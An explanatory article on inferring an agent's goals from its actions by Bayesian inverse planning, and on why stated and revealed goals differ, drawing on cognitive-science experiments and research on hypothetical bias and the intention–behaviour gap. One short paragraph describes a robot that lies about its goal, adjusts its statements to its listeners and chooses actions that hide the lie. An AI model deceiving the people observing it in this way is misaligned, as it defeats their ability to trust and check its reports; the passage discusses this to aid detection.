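# Inferring a robot's goals from what it does and from what it says

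## How inverse planning infers a goal from actions

Bayesian inverse planning is a model from cognitive science of how an observer infers an agent's goal from its actions. The observer assumes that the agent plans its actions to reach some goal, predicts what the agent would probably do for each possible goal, and favours the goals that would make the observed actions likely. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a dot on a screen. Psychologists use the model to explain how people understand one another's behaviour, and engineers use it to build machines that infer their users' goals.

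Philosophers and psychologists held the idea informally before anyone wrote down the mathematics. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called it taking the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent and expecting it to do what serves its desires given its beliefs. Infants seem to do something similar. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe describe experiments by the psychologists Gergely, Csibra and colleagues in which infants watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. After the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it went straight, which psychologists read as surprise. Infants who had first watched the same jumps with no obstacle in the way looked equally long at both movements.

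### A robot in a corridor

A robot, the agent, stands in the middle of a corridor, with a charging dock five squares to its left and a storeroom five squares to its right. At each moment it moves one square left or right. Its goal, the outcome its planning aims at, is either to reach the dock or to reach the storeroom. An observer can see the corridor and the robot's movements, and has to infer which of the two goals it has.

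Before the robot moves, the observer has a probability for each goal, the prior. Suppose it is one half each. Every step is then a piece of evidence, and its likelihood under a goal is how probable that step would be if the robot had that goal. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the observer's probability for each goal after the evidence:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

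With only two goals it is easier to work in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(actions | storeroom) / P(actions | dock)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a step is equally probable under both goals, the ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing about the goal from that step.

Bayes' rule does not supply the likelihoods. Inverse planning gets them from a model of how the agent plans, and the usual choice is the Boltzmann policy, which takes its name from a formula in statistical physics:

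P(action | goal) = exp(β × Q(action)) / (sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions)

Here Q is the negative of the cost of the best plan that begins with that action and ends at the goal. An action that starts a low-cost plan has a higher Q and is more probable. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) explains that the agent moves at random when β is zero and always takes the best action in the limit as β goes to infinity. An agent that chooses this way is called Boltzmann-rational.

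In the corridor let every step cost 1, and suppose that the robot's goal is the storeroom, *d* steps away. The best plan that begins with a step right costs *d*. The best plan that begins with a step left costs *d* + 2, since the robot must take the wrong step, undo it, and then walk the *d* steps it had to walk anyway. So Q is −*d* for a step right and −(*d* + 2) for a step left. The distance cancels, and

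P(right | storeroom) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β))

With β = ln 2, or about 0.69, exp(−2β) is one quarter, so a robot bound for the storeroom steps right with probability 0.8. By symmetry, a robot bound for the dock steps right with probability 0.2. Each step right therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the storeroom, and three steps give a ratio of 4³ = 64. An observer who starts with even odds ends with odds of 64 to 1 for the storeroom, a probability of about 0.985.

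The inference also depends on the prior. If the observer had started with odds of 9 to 1 for the dock, perhaps because the robot's battery was low, the same three steps would leave the odds at about 7 to 1 for the storeroom. Some models build in such expectations. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), a system that infers goals from written descriptions assigns nearby goals a higher prior probability than distant ones.

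The value of β matters even more. At β = 0.1, three steps right give odds below 2 to 1, and at β = 2 they give more than 160,000 to 1. An observer who does not know β can infer it along with the goal, as the model in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark* does. Suppose the robot is as likely to be wandering at random (β = 0) as to have β = 0.69. A randomly wandering robot takes three steps right one time in eight whatever its goal, so allowing for this possibility lowers the odds for the storeroom from 64 to 1 to a little under 5 to 1.

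Researchers model the agent's mistakes in different ways. The early model of Baker and colleagues computes Q by assuming that the agent will keep making mistakes after the current step, so a wrong turn carries a somewhat larger penalty than it does in the corridor. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which is about robots that imitate a task from a few demonstrations, uses two β parameters. One governs how well the demonstrator chooses an overall strategy, and the other governs how closely the movements follow the most efficient way of carrying it out. This makes it possible to distinguish a good plan carried out clumsily from a bad plan carried out skillfully.

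In all versions of inverse planning, an action is informative only relative to the actions that the agent could have taken but did not. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), which extends the approach to pairs of people, states this explicitly. If a shut door blocked the corridor on the robot's left, the robot would step right with probability 1 under either goal, so its three steps would not change the odds.

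### Whether people infer goals in this way

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested this last point in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze that contained three marked objects, A, B and C. They told the viewers that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the objects. The animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each object was to be the goal. Some mazes had a solid wall between the start and the objects, and others had a wall with a gap in it.

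The gap changed what people inferred from identical movements. When the wall was solid, a dot that went round it could be heading for A or B, and people rated the two about equally. When the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B, people who saw the dot go round anyway rated B much lower, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

The researchers compared the ratings with four models. In the first, the agent has a single fixed goal, as in the corridor. In the second, the goal may change along the way, and in the third, the agent may have a subgoal to reach before its final goal. The fourth is a rule of thumb that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards. Two further experiments used related displays. In one, 16 people saw the whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier moment. In the other, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and predicted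 the route from a new starting point. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements.

| Model | Goal at the pause | Goal at an earlier moment | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb reaches 0.96 on the same task, almost matching the figure of 0.97, because on most trials the dot simply heads for its goal and any sensible method gives the same answer. Better evidence comes from the trials that Baker and colleagues designed so that the models' predictions would differ. At one point in the mazes with a gap, the dot's latest movements fitted A and B equally well, but its whole route favoured A because it had ignored the short cut. People took the whole route into account and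 rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule of thumb rated them nearly the same.

The corridor example also shows why the fixed-goal model performed poorly. Suppose the robot takes three steps right and then three steps left. If the observer assumes a fixed goal, the likelihood ratios cancel and the odds return to even. If the observer instead assumes that after each step there is a one-in-four chance that the robot picks its goal afresh by tossing a fair coin, the same six steps give a probability of about 0.90 that it is now heading for the dock. This second model gives recent steps more weight than old ones, which is roughly what people did when they watched a dot that changed direction.

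No single model in the table fits people's judgments best in every column. The changing-goal model fits best in two columns and the subgoal model in the third, where people had watched the dot pass through the same unmarked spot from several starting points and came to expect it to do so again. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose which kind of goal to consider by asking which best explains everything they have seen. Their calculations are consistent with this, since in each experiment the model that matched people best also gave the full set of displays the highest probability. However, they made that comparison after the fact, and the participants came from one university's subject pool and judged very simple mazes.

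Later work also uses inverse planning. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 participants watched a single move of some coloured blocks and chose which of two final arrangements the agent was aiming for. They also did the reverse task, judging which of two first moves the agent had made after seeing the starting and final arrangements. The two tasks go together because an observer who infers goals by inverting a model of planning must also be able to use that model to predict actions from goals.

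### Adding beliefs to goals

In the mazes, the dot and the viewers could both see everything, so viewers did not have to work out what the dot believed. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) uses scenes in which the agent cannot see everything. A hungry student leaves an office to buy lunch from a food truck. There are three trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots, and a building hides one of the spots from the student's view. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, so they infer a goal that never appears in the scene.

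To reach such a conclusion, the observer needs a model that gives probabilities for what the student sees from a given spot, what he then believes given what he saw and believed before, and what he does given his beliefs and desires. The last of these comes from the Boltzmann policy, with penalties for walking and rewards for each kind of food. The observer then applies Bayes' rule to combinations of belief and desire, because neither can be inferred on its own. For example, walking round the building makes sense only if the student wanted something else and thought it might be there.

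Sixteen participants rated desires and beliefs in 73 such scenarios. The model's correlation with their ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The correlations fell to 0.72 and about zero in a version where the student always knows where the trucks are, and to 0.75 and 0.10 in a version where walking takes no effort. A set of motion cues with ten fitted weights did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but much worse on desires (0.62). In a second experiment, participants inferred the locations of three hidden food carts from the agent's path. The full model's correlation with their judgments was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the motion cues. Baker and colleagues left out five scenarios whose paths did not fit a rational agent, so the figures mainly describe how people interpret behaviour that makes sense.

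Allowing for the possibility that the robot has false beliefs makes its actions weaker evidence of its goal. In the corridor example, suppose the observer thinks there is a one in ten chance that the robot has its map reversed. Three steps to the right then favor the storeroom by about 8 to 1, down from 64 to 1. More steps to the right can never raise the odds above 9 to 1, because a robot that wants the dock and has a reversed map walks exactly like one that wants the storeroom and has a correct map.

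### Agents that plan only a short way ahead

The Boltzmann policy also assumes that the agent knows the true cost of each action, because Q is the cost of the best plan. The agent's mistakes are therefore slips in choosing between actions. But real agents often go wrong because they have not thought far enough ahead, as when they set off, find the way blocked, and turn back.

Suppose the storeroom is locked and the key hangs beside the dock. The best plan for either goal now starts with going left. If the robot takes three steps right and then comes back, the Boltzmann observer assigns each step the same probability under both goals, so its odds stay even. Most people would say the robot wanted the storeroom and had forgotten about the key, because a robot that wanted the dock had no reason to go right.

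*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduces Sequential Inverse Plan Search, a method that can draw this conclusion. It models the agent differently, as having a limited search budget, which is the number of possible future states the agent will examine before it stops searching. The size of the budget is random, with medium values the most common. The search is also somewhat random, and favours states that look easy to reach and close to the goal. When the budget runs out, the agent follows its plan to the most promising state it has found, then searches again. It also searches again if it lands in a state it did not plan for.

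The observer cannot see the agent's budget or plan, and there are far too many possible plans to sum over. The method therefore keeps a collection of guesses, called particles. Each particle consists of a goal and a plan that an agent with that goal might have formed so far. The method begins by drawing goals from the prior. Each time the agent moves, the method runs a short search to extend any plan that does not yet cover the new moment. It then compares what each particle's agent would have done with what the real agent did, and raises or lowers the particle's weight accordingly. The posterior probability of a goal is the total weight of the particles that have it.

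Without correction, this process tends to put nearly all the weight on a few particles. When that happens, the method draws a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to their weights, which removes poor guesses and duplicates good ones. It then proposes changes to the remaining particles. One kind of change replaces a particle's goal with one near the agent's current position, which can restore a goal that was dropped too early. Another replans from about the point where the particle's predicted path diverged from the agent's actual path. This can turn a particle in which the robot fetched the key immediately into one in which it went to the locked door first.

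Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method in a maze of locked doors, single-use keys and coloured gems. In one trajectory, the agent picks up a key, leaves, and has to return for a second key that it needs for the blue gem. In another, it uses its first key on a door on the way to the blue gem, without realising that it needed to collect the two keys at the bottom of the maze, and can then never reach the gem. The method identified the goal correctly in both. In a pilot study with eight people and ten trajectories, six of which were clumsy or failed, its posteriors correlated at 0.89 with people's judgements. A standard Boltzmann observer reached 0.51, even though the researchers had given it advance access to all the paths so that its calculations would be accurate. It handled backtracking badly because Boltzmann noise makes it fairly probable that an agent will undo its own steps for no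 reason. The observer therefore kept favouring the yellow gem after the agent had clearly turned round to fetch something else.

Eight people is a small sample, and a closer match to people does not imply greater accuracy. Three quarters of the way through the trajectories in the gem maze, the new method ranked the true goal first 74 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the privileged Boltzmann observer. However, the new method put more probability on the true goal (0.61 against 0.42). It also needed only about three seconds to prepare, while a Boltzmann observer without the advance access needed nearly an hour. The new method saves this time because it models an agent that does not plan everything in advance, so the observer does not have to either.

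### What actions leave open

Better models of planning do not help when two goals call for the same actions. If a workshop lies just beyond the storeroom, three steps right still give a likelihood ratio of 64 to 1 against the dock, but each step has a ratio of 1 between the storeroom and the workshop until the robot reaches the storeroom door. The first part of almost any plan serves several goals, and people in the 2009 maze experiments were also unsure of the goal early on.

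Inferring a goal gets harder as the number of possible goals grows. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) asked 100 people to watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word being spelt, which could be any English word of three to eight letters. Depending on the scenario, the blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words. If the letter i goes on top of n and k, "pink" is a natural guess. If t then goes on top of p, "pink" becomes unlikely, because someone spelling that word would not have covered the p. People corrected their guesses in this way, which requires a model of planning, and they were more accurate than a program that only completed partial words.

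Some scenarios were garden paths, in which the early moves suggested one plausible word but were actually preparation for another. People were slow to give up the wrong words. An ideal Bayesian who weighed every possible word from the start should have avoided this mistake. The model that most resembled people considered only two guesses at a time. Its lead was modest, with an overlap with people's guesses of at most 0.36, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.31 for the ideal Bayesian. Still, the result suggests that early ambiguity hurts human observers both because the actions fit many goals and because the observer may not have thought of the right one.

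More evidence usually solves this problem, because the robot will eventually stop at the storeroom or walk past it. Observers can also use cues other than the actions themselves. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) describes experiments on two such cues, the timing of the actions and whether the agent could achieve a given goal.

More observation does not remove the other limit. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn if they already knew what the agent would do in every situation. They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives a numerical score to each action in each state and plays the role of the goal. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, so it contains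 all of the agent's rationality, biases and blind spots. A pair fits the agent if applying the planner to the reward function produces the observed behaviour.

Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour, so the two together fit the observations perfectly.

That planner is contrived, but others are less obviously so. Reversing both the goal and the planner in the true pair produces the same behaviour. The agent then wants the opposite of what it seemed to want, and plans so badly that it always achieves the opposite of what it wants. In the corridor, reversing the planner amounts to changing the sign of β. A robot that wants the storeroom and has β = 0.69 steps right with probability 0.8. So does a robot that wants the dock and has β = −0.69, because a negative β makes it prefer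 the worse action. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is 1 at every step, so observing the robot in more corridors would not help to tell them apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of the paper arguing that choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour does not work. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A very short program can produce the behaviour from any pair that fits it, by applying the planner to the reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Several absurd pairs are barely more complex than the behaviour, which makes them close to the simplest possible. In one, the agent wants nothing and follows its habits. In another, the agent is rewarded only for doing, at each moment, exactly what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible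 account of a human is longer because it has to specify which actions are biased, in what direction and by how much.

The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. A proof shows that the absurd pairs are nearly as simple as possible, given a reasonable programming language. The claim that the sensible pair is more complex is a conjecture, and they label it as one. Human biases are complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program for that behaviour might use the real goals and the real biases. A similar argument would count against finding the laws of physics by looking for simple ones, since a theory that the world does whatever it does is also short once someone has supplied the list of events.

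This objection does not rule out the reversed pair, which is longer only by the few symbols needed to write two minus signs. A preference for simplicity might favour the unreversed pair by, say, 8 to 1 for three extra bits of program, but observing more behaviour cannot increase that advantage. This is little protection for anyone who wants to help the agent, because the two pairs imply opposite ways of helping.

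The usual reply, which Armstrong and Mindermann accept, is that the observer must assume something about the agent's rationality. They call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as acting reasonably and do not follow from observation. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. In the corridor, the single assumption that β is positive rules out the backwards robot, so three steps right again favour the storeroom.

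Research on inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour, has examined how wrong the observer's assumption about the agent can be before the inference fails. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that an observer who assumes perfect optimality has no margin for error, while one who assumes Boltzmann rationality has a considerable margin. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β. The corridor shows why this holds when β has the right sign, since a wrong value makes the observer too sure or too hesitant but doesn't change which goal seems most likely. But for a wide class of models, any error about how the agent discounts the future, or about what its actions lead to, can make the inference fail. *Partial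 Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also shows that none of the three standard models of behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality, is robust to small differences between the agent's behaviour and what the model assumes.

These results apply to an observer who considers every possible reward function. The observer in the corridor knows that the robot has one of two goals, and so can infer the goal with a much rougher model of the robot. Restricting the possible goals is itself an assumption, and probably the most important one in the psychological experiments, where the possible goals were marked A, B and C on the screen.

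From a robot's actions, an observer can infer only a revealed goal, meaning the goal that best explains those actions under a stated model of the robot's planning and beliefs. If the robot also speaks, the observer can use its words as further evidence, but this requires additional assumptions. Suppose the robot says nothing and takes three steps right. An observer who assumes that it is fairly reliable and has its map the right way round will infer that its goal is the storeroom, at odds of 64 to 1. An observer who assumes that it does everything backwards will infer the dock at the same odds.

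## Why stated and revealed goals come apart

Suppose the robot can talk. In the middle of the corridor it says, "I want to get to the storeroom", and then takes three steps left, towards the dock. Someone who heard the robot but couldn't see it would expect it to end up in the storeroom, but the steps alone give odds of 64 to 1 in favour of the dock.

The storeroom is the robot's stated goal, the one it would have if its words were true in their ordinary sense. This definition sets aside whether the robot is honest or well informed. The dock is its revealed goal, the one that best explains its steps under the observer's model. Either or both can differ from the goal the robot is actually planning to achieve.

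### Sentences that only sound like goals

"Open the storeroom door" is an instruction that the robot may be passing on for someone else, and the robot may have no interest in the storeroom itself. "I'll reach the storeroom in five seconds" is a prediction, and a robot whose brakes have failed could make it truthfully while wanting to go somewhere else. "I promise to fetch your box from the storeroom" puts the robot under an obligation, which it can accept while preferring to charge its battery. "The storeroom is on the right" reports a belief and is compatible with any goal. "I'm going to get the key" names a subgoal, something the robot wants only as a step towards something else.

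An observer who mistakes a robot's intermediate goal for its final goal will see conflicts between its words and actions that do not exist. Suppose a robot says "I'm going to the dock" because the storeroom key hangs there. If the observer takes the dock for its final goal, the robot will seem to abandon that goal as soon as it leaves with the key.

Psychologists have to make a similar distinction when they write questionnaires. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) separates goal intentions, such as getting fit, from behavioural intentions, such as exercising five times a week. Most of the research measures behavioural intentions, so its findings are about whether people do the specific thing they said they would. Someone who intended to go to the gym but took up cycling instead did not act on that intention, but may still get fit.

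### The revealed goal is an inference too

Anyone in the corridor can see that the robot took three steps left, but whether those steps contradict what it said depends on what the observer assumes about the robot. An observer who thinks the robot has its map reversed will infer that its goal is the storeroom, as it said.

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), Alanqary, Lin and colleagues studied how people infer someone's goal when they see that person make mistakes. They extended the short-range planner of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues so that the agent can make three kinds of mistake. It can mistake its goal and for a while pursue something that only resembles what it wants, as when a person who wants to spell "fiery" has "firey" in mind. It can form a bad plan because it stops searching too soon. It can also slip and do something it had not planned. In the model, a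 goal mistake starts or ends with a fixed probability at each step, and a slip is a random choice among the other available actions. The observer has to infer the goal the agent had at the start.

The first experiment used the same kind of gem maze as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, with three gems as the possible goals. The 16 animations included efficient routes, brief slips, trips back for a key, and cases where the agent used up its keys and shut itself out permanently. Each animation paused at several points, and viewers picked the gem or gems that seemed most likely to be the goal. The researchers paid them for accuracy and analysed 18 people's answers.

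In one animation, the agent uses its key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without collecting the keys it needs to get further. As soon as the first door opened, viewers concluded that the agent wanted the red gem, although they could see that it would never get there. The new model inferred the same goal. A standard Boltzmann observer, which assumes that the agent has planned all the way to the end, lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow gem, the only one still within reach.

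The second experiment, with 27 people in the analysis, used lettered blocks and five possible words. In one animation, an agent trying to spell "pear" stacks "paer" and later corrects it. Viewers settled on "pear" once all four letters were in the tower. The Boltzmann observer rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". If the agent had announced "pear" at the start, its stated goal would have conflicted with the goal this observer inferred from its actions, but matched the one inferred using the fuller model.

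The full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the blocks, higher than any alternative's. But simpler models did slightly better on slips in the gem maze, and the Boltzmann observer did well with the blocks even on planning mistakes, perhaps because the agent undid them within a move or two. The researchers tuned every model to the viewers' answers, although the full model still did best under most other settings.

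People were better at inferring the goal than at describing what had gone wrong. After each of the last two animations, Alanqary and colleagues asked viewers whether the agent had made a mistake. Nobody reported a mistake when the agent hadn't made one. When it had, 81 per cent noticed in the gem maze and 70 per cent with the blocks, but viewers of the blocks correctly identified slips only 20 per cent of the time. An observer deciding whether to trust an agent's next statement needs to know what went wrong, because a slip and a lie call for different responses.

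### What can go wrong between a goal, words and actions

For stated and revealed goals to agree, the agent's goal has to shape both its words and its actions, and the beliefs that guide those actions have to be accurate. The two can conflict when any of these conditions fails, or when an observer misjudges what the actions are for. The easiest further test is to keep watching. If the robot turns round and ends up in the storeroom, its statement was right and only its steps to the left need explaining. If it parks at the dock and stays there, the problem is more likely to be the statement or the robot's ability to act on it.

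The conflict is harmless when the robot is only taking a detour, such as going left to fetch the storeroom key. No link has failed, and only an observer who doesn't know about the key sees a conflict. It ends when the robot picks up the key and heads right.

A robot acts on its beliefs, so a false belief can make its actions misleading about its goal. If it wrongly thinks the storeroom is on the left, going left is sensible given that belief. If shown a correct map, a robot with a false belief would turn round at once, while a robot on a detour to fetch the key would carry on.

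A robot can make a planning mistake without holding a false belief. For example, the robot may be heading for a back entrance on the left that needs a code. It knows it has no code but has not thought that far ahead, so the failure is in how it plans from its goal to its actions, and a new map would not help. If asked about the code, the robot would answer correctly, and the question might be enough to make it turn around.

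How long an error lasts is another clue. In an example from Alanqary and colleagues, a person who leaves home without their keys probably made a slip if they turn back after one step, but probably failed to plan if they turn back at the bus stop. People also fail to act on their intentions because they forget them. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) describes an experiment in which 8 per cent of healthy young people forgot what they had intended to do after a five-second delay, and 24 per cent forgot when something else divided their attention. Some mistakes are also irreversible, so a robot that never reaches the storeroom may still have been trying to get there.

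If the robot stays at the dock, the observer may have misheard it. Perhaps it said "I don't want to get to the storeroom" and a passing trolley drowned out the "don't". The link from goal to words then failed at the listener's end, which a recording would show. The same link can fail at the speaker's end if the robot speaks carelessly or vaguely, for example by saying "the store" when it means a cupboard beside the dock. A recording would then match what the observer heard, so the observer would need to ask which store the robot meant.

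A robot that lies deliberately misstates its goal, and it will probably lie again if asked a follow-up question. Better evidence of lying is that its statements change depending on what its listeners could do about them, or that it names the dock as its goal when it thinks the observer has gone. A robot that plans ahead will also choose actions that fit its lie, so its words and actions may not visibly conflict.

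A robot with poor self-knowledge can misstate its goals without being dishonest. The part that produces speech might read out the last task on the robot's schedule, with no access to what the planner is doing. Such a robot would name the storeroom to every listener, even if it lost something by being wrong, and it would be bad at predicting its own next steps. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who treated self-knowledge and honesty as separate assumptions. They wrote that research based on hypothetical choices has to assume that people often know how they would behave and that they have no special reason to hide their preferences. The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury later tested gambles with and without real payoffs, and concluded that people cannot imagine how they would act when the stakes are high.

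A robot's stated and revealed goals may differ because it changed its mind, even if its words and actions each matched its goal at the time. Suppose it wanted to go to the storeroom when it spoke, then noticed its battery level and decided to charge. Its statement is now out of date, and asking again would bring a new answer. In people, changes of mind account for a good deal of the gap between intentions and behaviour. Conner and Norman report seven studies of physical activity in which intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 when they had stayed stable over time, but at only 0.27 when they had shifted.

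Weakness of will applies more to people than to robots. A weak-willed agent still has the goal, knows how to reach it and has a workable plan, but does something more tempting instead. If asked again, it states the same goal, unlike an agent that has changed its mind. It also chooses differently when the temptation is distant. *Temptation* (2024) describes an experiment in which 82 per cent of people preferred $50 at once to $55 in four weeks, but only 37 per cent preferred the $50 when both payments were delayed by a further 26 weeks. The money was hypothetical, so these results show only what people said they would choose.

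### What people say they would pay

Economists have long trusted actions over words. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding the theory of consumer demand on observed purchases, an approach that became known as revealed preference. If a shopper buys basket A when they could also have afforded basket B, the purchase reveals a preference for A, and a consistent shopper will not buy B on another day when A is also affordable. This approach avoids questionnaires, but it still needs an assumption about beliefs, since a shopper who misread the label on A has revealed little about their tastes.

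When something has no market price, such as a coastline free of oil, economists have to ask people what they would pay for it. The difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay is called hypothetical bias. In 2001, John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 studies and estimated that people overstated by a factor of about three on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, rechecked that analysis and found that one of its main conclusions depended on two extreme values. In their own collection of 28 studies, stated payments averaged 2.60 times actual payments, but the median ratio was only 1.35, because a few very large ratios, up to 25, raised the average. The overstatement also grew with the amount stated. Their estimates imply almost none when people say they would pay $10, and a factor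 of two when they say $32.50.

A later review of 132 studies by Jerrod Penn and Wuyang Hu found that people said they would spend about twice what they did spend, according to Crane's *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018). *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) found a mean ratio of 2.11 and a median of 1.41 across 462 comparisons. For consumer goods, *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) put the average overstatement at 21 per cent. Fitzgerald's *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (2026), the newest overview, cites several recent experiments that found no significant difference between real and hypothetical stakes. Fitzgerald still considers the risk of bias substantial, especially for public goods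 such as environmental services. Judging by the medians, the typical overstatement is probably well under a half, and the famous factors of two and three come largely from a minority of studies.

The wording of the question makes a large difference. In the data of Atozou and colleagues, the mean ratio was 1.42 when researchers used a technique to reduce the bias and 2.52 when they did not. Penn and Hu found that warning people about the tendency to overstate closed 41 per cent of the gap, while asking how certain they were closed 99 per cent. If asking about certainty closes nearly all of the gap, many of the original answers were probably loose statements rather than lies.

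Inferring a goal from choices has no advantage over asking about it if the choices are hypothetical. Market researchers often have people choose repeatedly among imaginary products and then work out from the choices what each person would pay, a procedure much like inverse planning. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that these indirect methods overstated real payments by about 10 percentage points more than asking people directly what they would pay did.

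People sometimes understate how much they value something. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, cite travel research in which people's survey answers put a much lower value on saving time than their real journeys implied. In 39 of the studies they reviewed, the benchmark for real behaviour was a choice with some real consequences in a laboratory or similar setting, and in only seven was it behaviour in ordinary life that nobody had interfered with. Hu also questions how well the spending experiments captured real behaviour, because some participants knew that researchers were watching them. The size of the gap between stated and real choices is therefore uncertain, because researchers seldom have a clean measure of either.

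When people's stated preferences are used to predict their health choices, a predicted yes can be weaker evidence than a predicted no. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies that compared such predictions with what people later chose. The predictions were right for 89 per cent of those who took up the option and 52 per cent of those who turned it down. A predicted yes was therefore less than twice as likely for people who took up the option as for those who turned it down, while a predicted no was nearly five times as likely for those who turned it down. The 52 per cent figure is imprecise, with a margin of error from 32 to 72, but the imbalance is what one would expect if saying yes is easier than following through.

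### What people say they intend

Psychologists ask people what they intend to do and later check whether they did it. In *Unveiling the Multidimensional Nature of the Intention–Behavior Gap*, Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues describe two usual ways of measuring the gap: the share of the variation in behaviour that intentions leave unexplained, and the share of people with an intention who fail to carry it out.

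Correlations between what people intend and what they later do suggest a very wide gap. Sheeran and Webb report an average correlation of 0.53 across 422 studies. The most recent general estimate, from Conner and Norman (2025) in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, is 0.42 across 465 studies, which means that intentions explain about 18 per cent of the variation in what people do. For exercise, Yang, Li and Liu (2025) found a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*. *Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior* gives an estimate of 0.30 for saving energy at home and elsewhere. Results vary widely between studies, with correlations for exercise ranging from close to zero to 0.77.

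In Sheeran's 2002 review of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, a median of 47 per cent of people who intended to act did not, while only 7 per cent of those who did not intend to act acted anyway. People's stated intentions are therefore a much better guide to their behaviour when they say they won't act than when they say they will.

Some of the correlation between intentions and behaviour exists only because people intend to do what they already do. Someone who runs every Sunday will say that they intend to run next Sunday, which tells an observer who knows their habits little. When researchers allow for past behaviour, the correlation falls from 0.42 to 0.22, according to Conner and Norman's 2025 review. Experiments also suggest that changing people's intentions has a limited effect on their behaviour. Yang and colleagues cite a review in which interventions raised intentions to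 exercise by 0.45 standard deviations but exercise itself by only 0.15.

Participants in these studies often report their own behaviour as well as their intentions. In one large review that Conner and Norman (2022) cite, intentions and people's sense of control over the behaviour together explained 31 per cent of the variation in self-reported behaviour, but 20 per cent of the variation in objectively measured behaviour. Part of the apparent agreement between words and actions is therefore agreement between different self-reports.

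### The smoker who wants to quit

A man tells his doctor that he wants to stop smoking, then lights a cigarette outside the clinic. If actions show a person's real goal, he wants to smoke.

There is a reasonable case for this. His statement was easy to make and pleased the doctor, but he keeps spending money on cigarettes that harm his health, and he has turned down thousands of opportunities to stop. The research on payments and intentions is another reason to discount what he says, since people so often fail to do the worthwhile things they say they will do. His record is the better predictor of whether he will smoke this evening.

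Those who believe the man's statement can answer that his smoking is poor evidence of his goal. Inverse planning assumes that actions come from planning, and a habit may involve very little. Sheeran and Webb explain that intentions predict habitual behaviour less well than other behaviour because familiar surroundings trigger the habit without any decision. The man's choices with a cigarette in his hand may also differ from the ones he would make for next month, as people's choices about the $50 did. He may also do things that fit what he told the doctor, such as buying nicotine patches, throwing away half a packet and asking his friends not to offer him any more cigarettes. A model in which he simply wants to smoke has no good explanation for these actions.

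A third answer is that the question is badly posed because he has two goals. He wants the relief of this cigarette, and he wants to be a non-smoker next year. Sheeran and Webb note that many intentions involve this kind of conflict between what people want to do and what they feel they should do. An observer that allows him only one goal will keep revising its estimate, favouring quitting when he buys the patches and smoking when he lights up. More observation may not help, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave. The same behaviour could come from a man who likes smoking and is half-hearted about his health, or from one who badly wants to stop but gives far too much weight to the next ten minutes. Some researchers build this short-sightedness into the planner, which lets the observer consider the second possibility but does not show that it is true.

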